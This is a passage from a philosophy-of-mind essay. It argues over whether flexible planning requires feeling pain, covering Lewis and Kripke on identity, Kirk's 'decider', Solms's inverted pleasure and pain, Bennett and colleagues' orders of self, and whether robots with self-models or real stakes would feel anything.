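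Lewis disagrees with Kripke about pain. He thinks "pain" names whatever state plays a certain role, so it could have named a different state, just as "the prime minister" could have referred to someone else. On his view, the Martian, which plans around injuries exactly as we do, is in pain, whereas it has no pain if Kripke's theory is right and pain is the firing of C-fibres.

The comparison with heat also explains why many people find such identities unsatisfying. Once you understand how fast-moving molecules boil water and burn skin, there isn't much point in asking why they are also hot. But even if you understood exactly how a brain process made the cook drop the plate and protect the burnt palm, it would still seem sensible to ask why the process hurts. *Materialism and Qualia* treats this as a problem about what we can know and explain, so the identity could still be true.

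The open question is a bigger problem for the conceptual form of the claim, which says that "pain" simply means the state with a certain role. If that were so, asking whether a state with that role hurts would be like asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. This doesn't refute Lewis, since some truths about meaning are hard to see, but he does need to explain why the question seems open.

Part of Lewis's explanation uses the example of Vegemite, the yeast spread. If you have never tasted it, no amount of science will teach you what it tastes like. He thinks you lack certain abilities rather than information. For example, you can't recognise the taste, imagine it, or predict whether you would want a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. This is a plausible account of what it is to know a taste. But someone who wonders whether a bee feels anything wants to know whether the bee has any experience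 at all, not how to imagine it.

People often confuse the two forms of the identity claim. In an internet forum exchange, one person argued that living things need sentience for some kinds of planning. The example was a burn from a hot stove, which leaves the person free to decide what to do but not to ignore the injury. A sceptic replied that the first person was just using "sentience" to mean "reacting and planning". The first person denied this and said that sentience is identical to some of the brain's functional processes, since people stop responding rationally to things they can no longer feel. The sceptic found it just as plausible that experience is a side effect of some kinds of reasoning, and was left unsure exactly where they disagreed.

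The sceptic mistook the defender's empirical claim for a definition, like someone who is told that water is H2O and replies that the subject has changed to chemistry. But the sceptic was right to want more evidence, because feeling and rational planning could also fail together if one were a side effect of the other. The defender also argued that a side effect couldn't explain why people talk about their feelings. This is a serious problem for epiphenomenalism, but it doesn't show that every planner has feelings, because it concerns only creatures that have feelings to talk about.

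### Kirk's list of capacities

The philosopher Robert Kirk has tried to say exactly which capacities are enough for experience. He was the first to call unconscious duplicates of people "zombies", and later concluded that they are impossible. Hauser (2006), in *Zombies and Consciousness*, reviews Kirk's book of the same name and sets out his "basic package". A system with this package can:

- start and control its own behaviour, using information it has taken in or stored
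- acquire and retain information about its surroundings
- interpret that information
- assess its situation
- choose between different courses of action
- have goals

Kirk calls such a system a "decider". He thinks anything with conscious perception must be a decider, but a decider might still act on unconscious information, as people with blindsight seem to. For the system to have experience, the information must also be "directly active". This requires that the system can use the information as soon as it arrives, without prompting, and that the information affects its decision-making whether or not it is relevant to what the system is currently trying to do.

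Kirk's example is his cat, who sees a mouse nearby and hears a dog approaching. The sight and the sound affect her differently, and she can use either to change her goals. Kirk argues that she could take in information in this way only if there were something it was like for her. He considers it incoherent to suppose that a decider with directly active information had no experience.

Kirk argues that experience can't be something extra by imagining a zombie whose brain processes cause coloured patterns on the soles of its feet. The patterns match the processes perfectly but have no effect on the zombie, so it never notices them. Kirk thinks we would be just as unable to notice experiences that had no effects. He extends the argument to beings that match us only in function. Any extra ingredient of experience would either change how they function, which the example rules out, or have nothing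 to do with what they notice.

Hauser finds both versions compelling. The first is a good argument against epiphenomenalism, but the second, which extends it, seems weaker. If pain is a process in neurons, it affects what the cook notices and says, because the neurons do. A silicon chip could have the same effects without being that process. So a functional duplicate might lack pain even though our own pain has effects.

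Hauser also doubts that Kirk has explained why these functions, or any others, must come with experience. A robot whose smoke detector interrupts everything else it is doing seems to come close to direct activity. Kirk could say that the information isn't really *for* the robot, but he would then have to explain what would make information *for* the robot.

Even if Kirk is right, his view doesn't support the necessity claim. A decider assesses its situation and chooses between courses of action in pursuit of its goals, and Kirk allows that it might do this without experience. His extra condition concerns perception and doesn't require anything to feel bad, so a conscious Vulcan could meet it.

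### Swapping pleasure and pain

Solms and colleagues hold that a valenced, qualitatively distinct and prioritised state just is a feeling. They think this identity is easier to see with feelings than with perception. Someone could perhaps process colours without any experience, but Solms and colleagues doubt that feeling could occur without it.

Solms and colleagues support this claim with a version of John Locke's inverted spectrum. Grass might look to you the way blood looks to me, and we would both still call grass green and stop at red lights. They argue that swapping pleasure and pain would change behavior, because someone who enjoyed burns and hated food would make choices that soon killed them.

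This is true if we swap the whole states, including their effects. But the same happens with computed values. In the two-route program, the short route through the thorns was worth 3 and the detour 4.58. If we change the value of the thorns from −6 to 6, the short route is worth 6 + 0.9 × 10, or 15. The simulated animal then takes the short route, though presumably nothing in the program feels good or bad.

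Suppose instead that we swap only how the states feel and keep all their effects the same. Burns now feel wonderful, but people still scream and pull away, so they survive as well as before. This scenario is bizarre and may well be impossible. But if we say it is impossible because the feeling can't be separated from its effects, we are assuming what the argument was meant to show.

Solms and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in a footnote. Their argument shows only that *if* an affective state is conscious, there are constraints on how it can feel. A felt state that drives an animal away from fire may have to feel bad, but it doesn't follow that every state that drives an animal away from fire is felt.

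They also report that the philosopher Thomas Nagel accepts that an affective zombie, which functions as we do but never feels good or bad, is logically impossible. Nagel is a surprising ally because he is famous for arguing that objective descriptions leave out what experience is like. But he doesn't share Lewis's reasons. Nagel's *The Psychophysical Nexus* (2002) rejects attempts to reduce the mental to the physical by analysing mental concepts in terms of function. He holds that the felt side of experience is real and irreducible, and looks for a non-dualist account of how it connects to the brain. If affective zombies are impossible for a reason like that, the reason isn't that feeling bad consists in playing a role.

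### From valence to a self

*Why Is Anything Conscious?* (Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica, 2024) starts with organisms that have to stay alive. Natural selection makes some states of the world attract an organism and others repel it. A bacterium can move towards glucose without having any concept of glucose. For Bennett and colleagues, this attraction and repulsion, or valence, comes first, and organisms come to represent objects by learning what causes it.

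They describe learning in terms of policies, which are constraints on what an organism does. Let *I* be the situations an organism meets, *E*(*I*) everything its body could do in them, and *O* the part of *E*(*I*) that keeps it fit. If *E*(*π*) is everything that a policy *π* allows, the policy is correct when

*E*(*I*) ∩ *E*(*π*) = *O*

The symbol ∩ means the elements that two sets share. Suppose an animal at a thorn bush can push through, go round or wait, and only the last two are safe. A correct policy allows it to go round or wait, but not to push through. Many policies could be correct for an animal's past experience, and Bennett and colleagues cite a proof that animals adapt fastest if they prefer the ones that rule out the least, which are those with the largest *E*(*π*).

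An animal also has to distinguish what it does from what merely happens. Bennett and colleagues imagine Bob, who has seen Alice wear a raincoat only when it rains. If he wants rain, he might conclude that he should force her to put on the coat. To avoid this mistake, he has to represent "Alice put on the coat because of me" separately from "Alice put on the coat". What his interventions have in common can then serve as a representation of himself, which Bennett and colleagues call a first-order self.

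With a second-order self, an animal can also predict how another animal sees it. A raven that knows a rival is watching may pretend to hide food in one place and later move it to another. A third-order self makes an animal aware that it is self-aware. Bennett and colleagues arrange these abilities in stages:

| Example | What the stage adds | Something it is like to be one? |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | Nothing | No |
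| Protozoan | Responses fixed by natural selection | No |
| Nematode | Learning from valence | No |
| Housefly | First-order self | Yes |
| Cat | Second-order selves | Yes |
| Human | Third-order selves | Yes |

They then argue that access consciousness at the human level requires phenomenal consciousness. If information is available for reasoning and report, the creature must be able to communicate it. To communicate, a speaker has to predict what the listener will think the speaker means, which requires a second-order self. The speaker must also understand the effects of its own actions, which requires a first-order self, and there is something it is like to have one.

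This standard for access is much higher than Block's, which doesn't require speech. Bennett and colleagues also think the first-order self is what lets an organism plan complex interactions. If they are right that having such a self involves experience, that is enough to support the claim that flexible planning requires phenomenal consciousness.

The equation for policies can't supply that step, because it specifies only which behaviour a policy allows. Bennett and colleagues bring in experience later, when they discuss quality. An organism made of many cells has many competing drives, and hunger and thirst can be equally strong while involving different patterns of these drives. They call this a difference in quality. The first-order self is part of everything the organism does and has a quality of its own, so they conclude that it is what it is like to be that organism. But "quality" first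 meant a difference between patterns of drives, and by the conclusion it means a way of feeling. Solms and colleagues made much the same move in their argument about weight and height.

A first-order self also seems too easy to build. Bennett and colleagues equate it with reafference, the ability to separate the effects of your own movements from other changes. If a robot turns its camera 10 degrees right and the image shifts 15 degrees left, it can attribute 10 degrees of the shift to its own movement and 5 to something moving in front of it. The two-route program also tracks what follows from each of its animal's actions.

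Bennett and colleagues would probably answer that computers are different because people design their abstractions from the top down, cut off from the valence that drives living cells. That difference is real, but this answer makes living cells the source of feeling, and a robot without them could still distinguish its own actions from other events and plan accordingly.

Their view of the nematode is also hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument. They first write that all living systems experience the world through their bodies, and that there is something it is like to do so. Later they say that nematodes learn from valence but that there is nothing it is like to be one. If the later statement is right, valence can guide an animal's learning without being felt, as defenders of the dispensability claim say.

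### A dilemma for the necessity claim

Even if the identity claim is true, planning might not require feeling. On the conceptual form of the claim, whether it does depends on how we specify the role. If a state feels bad whenever it counts against an action in a comparison of predicted outcomes, then the two-route program feels bad about the thorns, though it does only a few lines of arithmetic. Most people would take that as a sign that we had described the role badly.

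Lewis doesn't have to accept this result. His pain role includes everything that is common knowledge about pain, and a state counts as pain only if it comes near enough to playing the whole role (he admits that "near enough" is vague). A penalty of 6 causes no distress, wincing or wish for it to stop, so it doesn't come very near. On this richer definition the program isn't in pain, but it still weighs harm against benefit and changes its route when the circumstances change. The program is therefore a counterexample to the necessity claim, unless the pain role is defined so thinly that a trivial program counts as suffering.

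If pain is a particular process in human brains, the empirical form of the claim avoids this problem but applies only to creatures that have that process. Perhaps people can't weigh an injury without it, but the Martian could do so with its cavities and a machine could do so with a chip, so the requirement would be biological at most.

A defender might try to combine the advantages of both forms. On this view, scientists could discover that pain is a functional process, which different materials can carry out, even though that isn't what the word "pain" means. Solms and colleagues seem to have something like this in mind. The claim would then cover Martians and machines, and it wouldn't matter that the question of why the process hurts still seemed open. But the evidence would come mainly from humans, in whom the function and the neurons always occur together, so we couldn't tell from it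 whether pain is the function or the neurons that carry it out. The defender would also have to say how rich the function is.

### Would a richer role help?

The usual response is to add conditions that simple programs fail, most often a model of oneself and a risk of ceasing to exist. Solms and colleagues say that their artificial agent has "skin in the game", unlike a language model, whose mistakes don't affect its survival. Bennett and colleagues similarly write that "death grounds meaning". The two-route program fails this second condition because its survival doesn't depend on whether its simulated animal dies of thirst.

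These conditions rule out the least plausible cases, but it is less clear why a risk of destruction should turn a computed penalty into a feeling. Two robots might run the same program and both be low on power. If the first robot's battery dies, its memory will be lost for good. The second robot's memory is backed up in another building, but it has no record of this. They make the same calculations and head for the same charger. If real stakes make the difference, only the first robot feels anything, and an engineer could end that feeling by secretly copying its memory. This is no more believable than pain that depends on whether strangers are alive.

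Solms and colleagues could say that the role depends on how the robot represents its stakes. The two robots would then be alike, but a false belief about survival would fill the role as well as a true one, so real survival would no longer be part of it. They might accept that, because their own agent only "survives" in a virtual world. They report that Anil Seth, who doubts that computation alone is enough for consciousness, accepts that a robot with a physical body and real energy needs could be conscious. But we can easily imagine such a robot and still wonder whether running low on power feels like anything.

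A self-model seems more relevant, because pain always belongs to someone. But a robot can record its position, battery level and damage, and label them as its own. If this self-model is too simple, the defender needs to say what a richer one would contain, without including experience.

Each added condition also weakens the link between feeling bad and planning. If feeling bad takes planning, a self-model and real stakes, a system that lacks the last two can plan without feeling bad. The added conditions might still be useful for thinking about animals. Every animal can die, and even a housefly seems to keep track of its own movements, so these conditions exclude many machines but few animals.
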